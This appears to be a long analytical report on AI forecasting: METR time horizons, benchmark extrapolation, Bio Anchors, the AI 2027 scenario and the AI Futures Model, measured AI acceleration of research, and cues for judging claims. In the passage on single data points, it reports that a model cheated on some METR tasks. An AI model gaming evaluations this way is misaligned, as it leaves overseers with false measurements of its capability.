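On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80 per cent horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that the experts expected by December had therefore already happened. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

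The latest measurements come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's results in November 2026. The new set of tasks includes much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

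If a working week means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 80 and 50 per cent horizons is the same as for GPT-5, the 80 per cent horizon would be about seven hours. That figure is twice the experts' median and close to the forecast from the recent, faster trends, although it relies on a rough conversion between different sets of tasks.

The panel's longer-range forecasts departed further from any trend. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80 per cent success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, a seven-month doubling reaches eight hours in September 2027, and a four-month doubling in February 2027. The experts in effect followed the slower trend until December 2026 and then assumed that progress would slow sharply.

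### The choices inside a simple rule

The starting date of a trend line can affect a forecast more than any later calculation. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose one in January 2026, when the best model had a 50 per cent time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because she knew that growth might have sped up. Greenblatt's rate for 2025 would have given about 30 hours.

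In February METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure, about a working week, lies between her two forecasts. Her first looks too low and, with a few weeks of the year left, her second looks too high. Todd describes being similarly unsure in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends.

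Using only recent models isn't always better, because with fewer models a single unusual release can change the slope. On 20 April, extending the 80 per cent horizon from the latest record, doubling every seven months, gave a forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. By 8 May the record was 3.1 hours, and the same method would have given 6.7. A line fitted through many models would have moved less, but a forecaster still has to decide how many to include.

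The scale matters just as much. The record 80 per cent horizon rose from 25 minutes in early August 2025 to 90 minutes on 20 April 2026, which happens to be almost exactly as long as the period from then until the end of the year. On a linear scale, another 65 minutes gives 2.6 hours. On a logarithmic scale, another rise by a factor of 3.6 gives 5.4 hours. (METR had changed some of its tasks in between, so the two starting figures are not perfectly comparable.)

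METR has good grounds for choosing the logarithmic scale, because an exponential curve fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did. An S-shaped curve, which levels off at some maximum, is harder to rule out because its early part looks exponential. METR warns that when such a curve is fitted, small changes in the data greatly change the predicted maximum. In February 2026 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that growth was about to level off. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) treats the episode as a lesson in trusting extrapolation. The releases did count against the Pennsylvania forecast, but no exponential in AI can continue forever, and the latest data points can't show when this one will stop.

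Percentages are also hard to extrapolate because they can't go above 100. Todd thinks he failed to appreciate that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Treating each doubling as an equal step works well for low scores but not for high ones, since doubling 60 per cent gives 120. Many statisticians would instead extrapolate the odds, p / (1 − p), which can double indefinitely without the percentage reaching 100.

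FrontierMath shows how much these choices can change a forecast. The best score was 2 per cent until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 24 per cent. Epoch AI later measured o3 at 18.7 per cent. At the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7 per cent. The table shows predictions for the end of 2026 that assume the score grows as it did in 2025.

| Score taken for the end of 2024 | Add the same number of points | Multiply by the same factor | Multiply the odds by the same factor |
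|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 79% | 828% | 96% |
| 18.7% (o3, measured by Epoch AI) | 63% | 89% | 67% |
| 24% (o3, reported by OpenAI) | 57% | 69% | 60% |

By September 2026 the actual score was 94 per cent. The forecast that used the odds and the oldest starting score came closest, but that is clear only in hindsight. In December 2025 a careful forecaster might have rejected the 2 per cent figure as out of date and chosen 60 or 67 per cent instead.

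Even a single point on the chart can depend on judgement. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Only five of its 228 tasks at the time took people 16 hours or longer, so it had few tasks long enough to measure such a model.

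The trend's slope is more reliable than its individual points. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have used stronger people on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

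Doublings may also not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating the growth rate from when models were passing through the easier range should have overestimated later growth, but growth actually sped up.

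### One surprise or many?

AI forecasters have been too slow on so many questions that the case against them seems overwhelming. But the questions are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are closely related, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. If n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

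n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With four questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2.

How surprising the tournament's four AI results were depends on whether they were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and a surprise that large should make them rethink their whole approach. If the results were completely correlated, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, the probability they gave the Olympiad result. For the domain experts, the range is from one in 500 to one in 12. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but a single mistake about its speed may explain all four forecasts.

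All the outcomes also come from one period, in which progress was fast and then sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. When growth speeds up, choosing the shortest window and the steepest scale will usually look best. If growth had slowed, the same choices would have produced the largest errors, and superforecasters would have been credited for their caution.

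Even in AI, forecasts of faster progress than the trend have sometimes been wrong. Before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt was fairly convinced by some arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, which might have raised the 50 per cent horizon to eight hours by August. It turned out to be two hours and 17 minutes. Extending the trend would have been more accurate than relying on the causal argument.

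Benchmarks also favour trend lines by producing clean, frequent measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's work with AI. For September 2026, Naam's extrapolation gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's.

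Part of that gap arises because Naam's extrapolation, based on a different index of AI ability, is much longer than the rough seven hours calculated above. But Mythos Preview's measured horizon of three hours and six minutes is still about 15 times as long as 12 minutes. METR says that its tasks, which it designed for automatic scoring, are tidier than most jobs and that models do worse on messier tasks. Its horizons can therefore follow the trend exactly while an employer sees much slower progress.

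METR's November update included some work that requires more judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. As long as every result is zero, there is no growth rate to extend, so any forecast of when models will manage this must be based on something other than a trend line.

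## Have detailed models of AI timelines done better than simple extrapolation?

A forecaster who has no scores to extend can extend a trend in something else, such as the computation used to train AI, and estimate separately how much of it a future ability will need. Ajeya Cotra did this in her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, which forecast when AI would match people at most intellectual work. The report is on both of Kokotajlo's lists, as an "outside view" and as an "inside view", because it uses personal judgement to combine several trend lines.

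### Bio Anchors as a division sum

Researchers measure training in FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic on a computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. If a human-level system would take N, and the computation available grows g-fold every year, the wait in years is

log(N / 10²³) / log(g)

Nobody knew N, so Cotra made several guesses from biology. One started from the computing capacity of the human brain. Another, 10⁴⁵, was an estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems have done during evolution. She took a weighted average of the guesses, which left a gap of roughly 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion.

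To calculate g, she multiplied the trends in AI spending, computing prices and algorithms. Better algorithms get the same performance from less computation, so researchers call the product "effective computation".

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared these assumptions with data from Epoch AI. He also checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved threefold a year, not the 1.3-fold they expected, which explains about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how long effective computation takes to grow by 12 orders of magnitude at different rates.

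| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Same, but algorithms improve 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Same, but algorithms improve threefold | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Everything as it turned out | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was in the 2050s, later than the first row, partly because she assumed that spending couldn't keep growing so fast.

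The 1.7 in the second row comes from the study that Cotra mainly relied on, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on general intelligence. The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still plenty to gain, than on easy ones such as AlexNet's.

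Errors in N matter less. A guess that is ten times too high delays the date by only 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth. Astral Codex Ten's argument that the choice between anchors made little difference seems too generous, though. Some of Cotra's guesses depended on how far ahead an AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years, and the computation required rose in proportion. A year is about 30 million seconds, so moving from one second to one year delays the date by more than 13 years at that growth rate. The guesses did little harm because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out, which may have been luck.

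### What the early critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened. In 2024 developers began giving models more computation to reason before answering, which steepened the time-horizon trend, but effective computation still tracks progress well. Yudkowsky also thought the 2050s were too late, because researchers would find better methods first if existing ones were going to take that long. Most current forecasts agree that the 2050s are too late, though existing methods turned out to be enough to bring the date forward.

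The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, beneath all the biology, Cotra's forecast rested on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. That assumption hasn't been a problem so far. Most of the forecast's error came instead from her estimate of algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist mentioned only in passing that she had spent the least time on this estimate and had taken it from one paper about image classifiers, as she had said herself.

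Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and also expected algorithms to improve faster. He objected that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain, changing quantities. It gave less than a 10 per cent probability to dates as early as today's median forecast.

Davidson's model added feedback, its most sophisticated part, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into the same model, the date moved to 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore changed the forecast by 13 years, three more than adding feedback did.

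Nobody can score these dates yet. The 2050s look wrong only in comparison with newer forecasts, which might also be wrong. The growth rates can already be checked against events, and Bio Anchors got them wrong at its simplest step, by extending the wrong past trend.

### The curve behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. (Scott Alexander also writes Astral Codex Ten, so he is not a neutral judge of this kind of forecast.)

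About 300 lines of code supported the early part of the story. The code estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80 per cent time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. One forecaster set the horizon a superhuman coder would need at 1.5 months, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years.

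They gave a probability of about 40 per cent to steady doubling and about 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This cannot exceed 45 months, by which time the horizon is infinite. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that the starting horizon and the target therefore hardly matter. The table shows how long each curve takes, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

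| Starting horizon | Target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row is absurd, but a Reddit user made the same change to the starting value in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

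titotal's main complaint was that the forecasters had fixed the 10 per cent without any uncertainty and with little evidence, although few numbers in the model mattered more. One of their arguments even pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign that the true trend was steeper than the published one. But if older models waited longer for release, the real gap between old and new models was longer than it looked, so the true trend was shallower.

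Lifland agreed to remove that argument, and his next version allowed the 10 per cent to vary. He still defended adjusting the numbers by judgement, whereas titotal wanted a curve fitted to data. Lifland wanted to test more parts of the model but didn't think this was possible without leaving out factors that matter. He considered the model the least bad one available.

The two curves can now be compared with events. For November 2026, nineteen months after publication, steady doubling gives a horizon of 4.7 hours and the accelerating curve gives 9.2, leaving out the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research. The rough estimate in the previous section was seven hours. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, from the same start, gives only 1.6 hours. The model did much better than the long-run trend because it started from a recent, faster doubling time, which a simple extrapolation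 could also have used. The data can't yet show whether the disputed accelerating curve is more accurate than steady doubling.

### Grading the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The figure depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while treating each separately gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84.

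They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. In the scenario, AI automated much of coding by early 2026, and Chinese developers were about six months behind, while one index put the gap at about four months. But unlike in the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by the summer of 2026, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. They thought their largest error was about public opinion, because a survey showed that people were paying much less attention to AI than predicted.

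These grades are self-assigned, and they compare events with the scenario, not with a trend line fixed on the day the scenario was published. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas most of the experts in the surveys predicted slower progress.

The scenario appears less accurate when compared with data from ordinary work. Naam calculates that it implies 80 per cent time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's use of AI.

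### A new model and a new cue

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a fuller model, called the AI Futures Model. It simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI labour combine to improve AI, which then supplies more labour. Its first milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

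The new model inherited the old problem. Changing the one parameter that sets whether successive doublings get easier could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By summer 2026 the group preferred another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the wait is

d × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

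where d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or roughly spring 2028.

Choosing a five-month doubling time took some judgement. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually good, and he chose five partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of two months would have moved the forecast to spring 2027, and 3.5 months would have moved it to late 2027.

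Kokotajlo found it encouraging that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. But he had supplied the guesses for all three, and the group admitted they might have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

Thomas Kwa's simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gave a later date. It has only eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions, and its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. This is a harder milestone than automated coding, so the gap between the two models' dates overstates their disagreement.

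### The measurement that surprised the model

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. For their main published evidence, they compared how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen before and after October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because,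 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This estimate can be used to test a forecast from the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. If METR is right, the model was poor at forecasting the quantity it was built to represent.

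Other specialists did no better. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect much acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues ran the same model many times with different parameter values and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. They must have kept fewer than one run in 25, so the new forecast depends on combinations of values that the modellers had thought unlikely. They also made several simple extrapolations. This time they were forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

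| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gave a later date when Kokotajlo and his co-authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029, and the others expected it later.

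The filtered model's forecast differs from those of the simple lines by less than a year and a half. The paper stresses that a straight line through recent progress, with no feedback, already reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. The forecast depends mostly on the new measurement, which METR had obtained by comparing two slopes on a chart.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

A model is more useful for interpreting such a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold, because AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms, and faster researchers contribute directly only to the algorithms. At Epoch AI's growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for computation and threefold for algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast for the overall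 rate of progress to double. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms also require experiments, which use computers as well as people. If computing and labour matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12.

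The economist's objection is that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more computers. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out training computation as the main cause of the acceleration, but not computation for experiments. If labour and computation contribute equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the computation for experiments would halve the labour needed, from nine times to 4.5 times. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that allowing for the extra computation would cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. However, he infers the extra computation from Anthropic's incentives, without figures for what it used.

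Tadepalli also doubts the polls. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the newest models. He converts this into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question assumed that researchers without the newest models would still have an older one, GPT-5.2, so the estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

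Randomly assigning people to different AI models makes it possible to measure a speed-up without asking them to guess it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because both groups used AI, it doesn't measure the benefit of AI over no AI. Repeating it with each new model would still give the AI Futures Model a better input than polls do.

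### What a line leaves out

Epoch AI has argued that a trend on existing tasks is weak evidence about tasks that AI cannot yet do. A trend on one benchmark ends when AI solves the benchmark, and it can't show whether AI that solves well-specified problems will also choose good research projects. These limits are a good reason to want a model. Bio Anchors dealt with them by assuming that enough computation would eventually produce every human ability, but this required a guess about how much computation would be enough, and no result so far has confirmed that guess.

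The AI Futures Model has a similar gap after its early milestones. An AI that surpasses people at AI research might still need data from hospitals, factories or law firms before it could surpass people at the work done there. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence covers only AI research, so it gives no reason to think that the step from AI research to other work is short.

The other argument for a model is that it can account for feedback, where AI changes the pace of AI research. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. If it stays there, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, to four times the old pace in the second year and eight times in the third, those three years will bring 14 years' worth. If easy ideas run out and progress returns to its old pace after a year, they will bring four. A straight line can represent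 only the first of these cases, and a forecaster needs some account of how AI affects research to choose among them.

However, a detailed model needs many numbers that data can't yet determine. Modellers set much of the model by judgement, which avoids fitting chance patterns but lets their own expectations influence the forecast. They also can't check the model against completed cases, because no automated coder or superhuman AI researcher exists yet. Their forecasts have moved a great deal. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months.

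It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but the record so far doesn't show that these models are more accurate than extrapolating a line through the right recent data. Bio Anchors forecast progress that was too slow because of one growth rate, AI 2027's horizon forecast did well because of another, and the AI Futures Model missed the acceleration it was built to predict.

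The models have been more useful for showing which quantities to measure. Few people were tracking effective compute before Bio Anchors, and the AI Futures Project had made research uplift central to its forecasts before METR published its report. Writing down every assumption also let critics find the weak ones. Nostalgebraist could identify the problem with Bio Anchors' estimate of algorithmic progress because Cotra had stated the number, named her source and said how little time she had spent on it.

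## Can surface cues tell a sound claim about AI from an unsound one?

Critics found the weak number in Bio Anchors by reading a long report closely. Most people give a claim about AI only a few minutes, so they judge it by surface cues, which are features anyone can see without working through the argument, such as who is speaking or how extreme the claim sounds. There seems to be no large set of AI claims already known to be true or false on which to test these cues. Researchers have run such tests on published scientific findings, and the results give some idea of how reliable a quick judgment is.

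### Guessing which findings will hold up

To replicate a finding, researchers repeat the study on new data and see whether the effect appears again. It often doesn't. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims and succeeded with 151.

The obvious cue is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Journals have long used 0.05 as the cutoff. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects that replicated 103 findings, mostly in psychology and economics. Before the results came in, researchers estimated in a survey how likely findings were to replicate, then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. The final market price served as the group's probability estimate. Market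 prices predicted the outcome correctly for 73 per cent of the findings, and survey averages did so for 66 per cent.

Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* reports how a one-cue rule did on the same findings. The rule predicts that a finding will replicate if its original p-value was below 0.005, which other researchers had already proposed as a stricter threshold for significance. It correctly predicted 74 of the 103 outcomes, one fewer than the markets.

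The rule works because journals mostly publish statistically significant results. Suppose many studies each have an even chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. The half that succeed get published, with a typical p-value of 0.0084, but an exact repetition of any of them would again have an even chance of succeeding. A cut-off near 0.005 therefore roughly separates the studies with a better than even chance of replicating from the rest.

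People also look at effect size and sample size, but the p-value already combines them. A correlation of 0.2 among 200 people and one of 0.4 among 50 both give a p-value of about 0.005. A reader who counts all three as separate points in a study's favour is partly double-counting.

The rule was more accurate for social psychology findings than for the rest. It correctly predicted 44 of the 54 findings in social psychology, compared with 41 for the markets. Of the other 49, it correctly predicted only 30, compared with 34 for the markets and 32 for predicting success every time.

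### A rule against structured groups

None of those forecasts came from structured analysis, but the repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, uses it. Participants read a claim and privately give a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that it will replicate. They then see one another's numbers and reasons, discuss them and estimate again. A formula combines the answers.

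*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports how a p-value rule, a market, a survey and structured groups performed on the same 29 claims. It is one of the few direct comparisons of a cue rule with structured analysis. The table shows its results beside others.

| Findings | Always guessing the commoner outcome | p-value rule | Market | Survey average | Structured groups |
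|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 published findings | 51% | 72% | 73% | 66% | – |
| 29 claims about COVID-19 | 66% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 64–66% |
| 25 claims in an early repliCATS test | – | – | – | – | 84% |
| 37 replications in the SCORE programme | – | – | 73% | – | 68% |

On the COVID-19 claims, the p-value rule did best, and the structured groups did no better than predicting success every time. The market opened at prices based on p-values, and when trading ended it was right about two fewer claims than when it opened. These differences are small, and the rule's lead of about three claims over the groups could easily be luck.

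Expertise didn't help the groups much either. After discussion, undergraduates got 66 per cent right and more experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, got 64. Scores on a statistics quiz were unrelated to accuracy.

The 84 per cent in the third row comes from *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. With only 25 claims, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 95 per cent, and the method's later results were near the bottom of that range. The newest results come from SCORE, a large US defence research programme that looked for cheaper ways to judge research. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, found that markets and structured groups ranked the claims equally well, with an AUC of 0.76 for both. Center for Open Science's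 *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76 and 78 per cent, but only for whichever scoring method did best. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, repliCATS alone had 38 formulas for combining its answers, so one of them was bound to look good.

Quick judgements by laypeople were the least accurate. Marcoci and colleagues describe a study by Suzanne Hoogeveen and others in which 233 people without expertise judged 27 findings. Those who read only a short description were right 59 per cent of the time. This rose to 67 per cent among those who also saw a plain-language rating of the statistical evidence, so one good cue brought their accuracy much closer to that of researchers.

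Adding more cues has not helped so far. SCORE also paid three teams to build automated systems that judged papers from many features. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these systems failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. Human forecasters can also fail when the task changes. In a different project, both markets and surveys were right half the time about whether established theories would hold in new settings.

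### Eight reasons not to listen

Arguments about AI catastrophe rarely come with statistical tests. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, lists cues a busy colleague might use instead to judge the case for existential risk ("x-risk"). Krueger wrote it from the point of view of someone who barely knew the arguments, and he thought several items rested on misunderstandings. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that six of the eight still made him distinctly more sceptical, even though he knew the arguments well.

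| Krueger's heuristic | Among Shah's six? |
|---|---|
| Only outsiders are worried, not experts | No |
| Past alarms about technology were wrong | Yes |
| Nobody can give a concrete account of how it would happen | Yes |
| The idea comes from science fiction | No |
| Nobody can test it | Yes |
| It is too extreme | Yes |
| My own AI systems are stupid | Yes |
| It is too far off to plan for | Yes |

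The two items Shah left out are both about where the claim comes from. The first was also false, since prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Shane Legg had voiced concern by then. A self-described senior safety researcher complained in a comment that Krueger had filled the list with straw men, which is fair for those two items.

Another commenter split "nobody can test it" into two cues. The first is that people do worse work without feedback. He considered this a serious difficulty, and it had kept him out of the field for years. The second is that one should believe only what someone has already verified. That can't be right for warnings, because a person has to act on a warning, or ignore it, before the outcome is known.

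Some of the cues are also out of date. A researcher whose systems were "dumb as doorknobs" had some reason to doubt that AI could outwit him, but models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. The abilities of current systems now favour the claim he doubted, even though the argument for it hasn't changed.

*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* defends giving some weight to the impression that a claim is ridiculous. In its example, Alice has good technical theories of why AI is dangerous, and Bob points to a long record of human progress. Alice's theories are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they could still be wrong, because even very good theories are hit and miss. A commenter replied that heuristics suit a first look, but that anyone who has studied the arguments should either find a real flaw or change their mind a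 good deal.

This goes too far. A reader who could check every step of an argument wouldn't need to know how similar arguments have fared, but nobody can check every step of an argument about machines that don't exist yet. The reader may have missed a flaw, and the record of similar theories is evidence of how likely that is. Shah's position is therefore reasonable, though it leaves open how much more sceptical he should be.

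### How far can one cue move a belief?

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a surface cue should change the odds that a claim is true. It multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the cue is among true claims than among false ones.

The p-value is an example of a good cue. Of the findings that replicated, 70 per cent had a p-value below 0.005, compared with 26 per cent of those that didn't. A p-value below 0.005 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.65, which raises an even chance of replication to 73 per cent. If the p-value is above 0.005, the ratio is 0.41 and the probability falls to 29 per cent.

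"Past doomsayers were wrong" works differently, because it affects how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose a woman gives a new technology a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, then hears a scientist warn about it. She assumes that such warnings are five times as common for dangerous technologies as for harmless ones, which raises her estimate to 21 per cent. Later she learns that people had raised the alarm about nine in ten harmless technologies. Even if someone warns about every dangerous technology, warnings are only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, times as common for dangerous technologies as for harmless ones, so her estimate should be 5.5 per cent.

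The record of false alarms makes the warning very weak evidence of danger. But it gives her no reason to go below the 5 per cent she started with, because a warning that people give about everything isn't evidence of safety either. If she had chosen 5 per cent because so few past warnings came true, she has already counted the record and can't count it again.

Double counting causes larger errors when there are many cues. Suppose a reader starts at 20 per cent and decides that each of Shah's six heuristics is half as common among true warnings as among false ones.

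| How the reader counts the six | Combined ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| As one cue | 1/2 | 11% |
| As three independent cues | 1/8 | 3% |
| As six independent cues | 1/64 | 0.4% |

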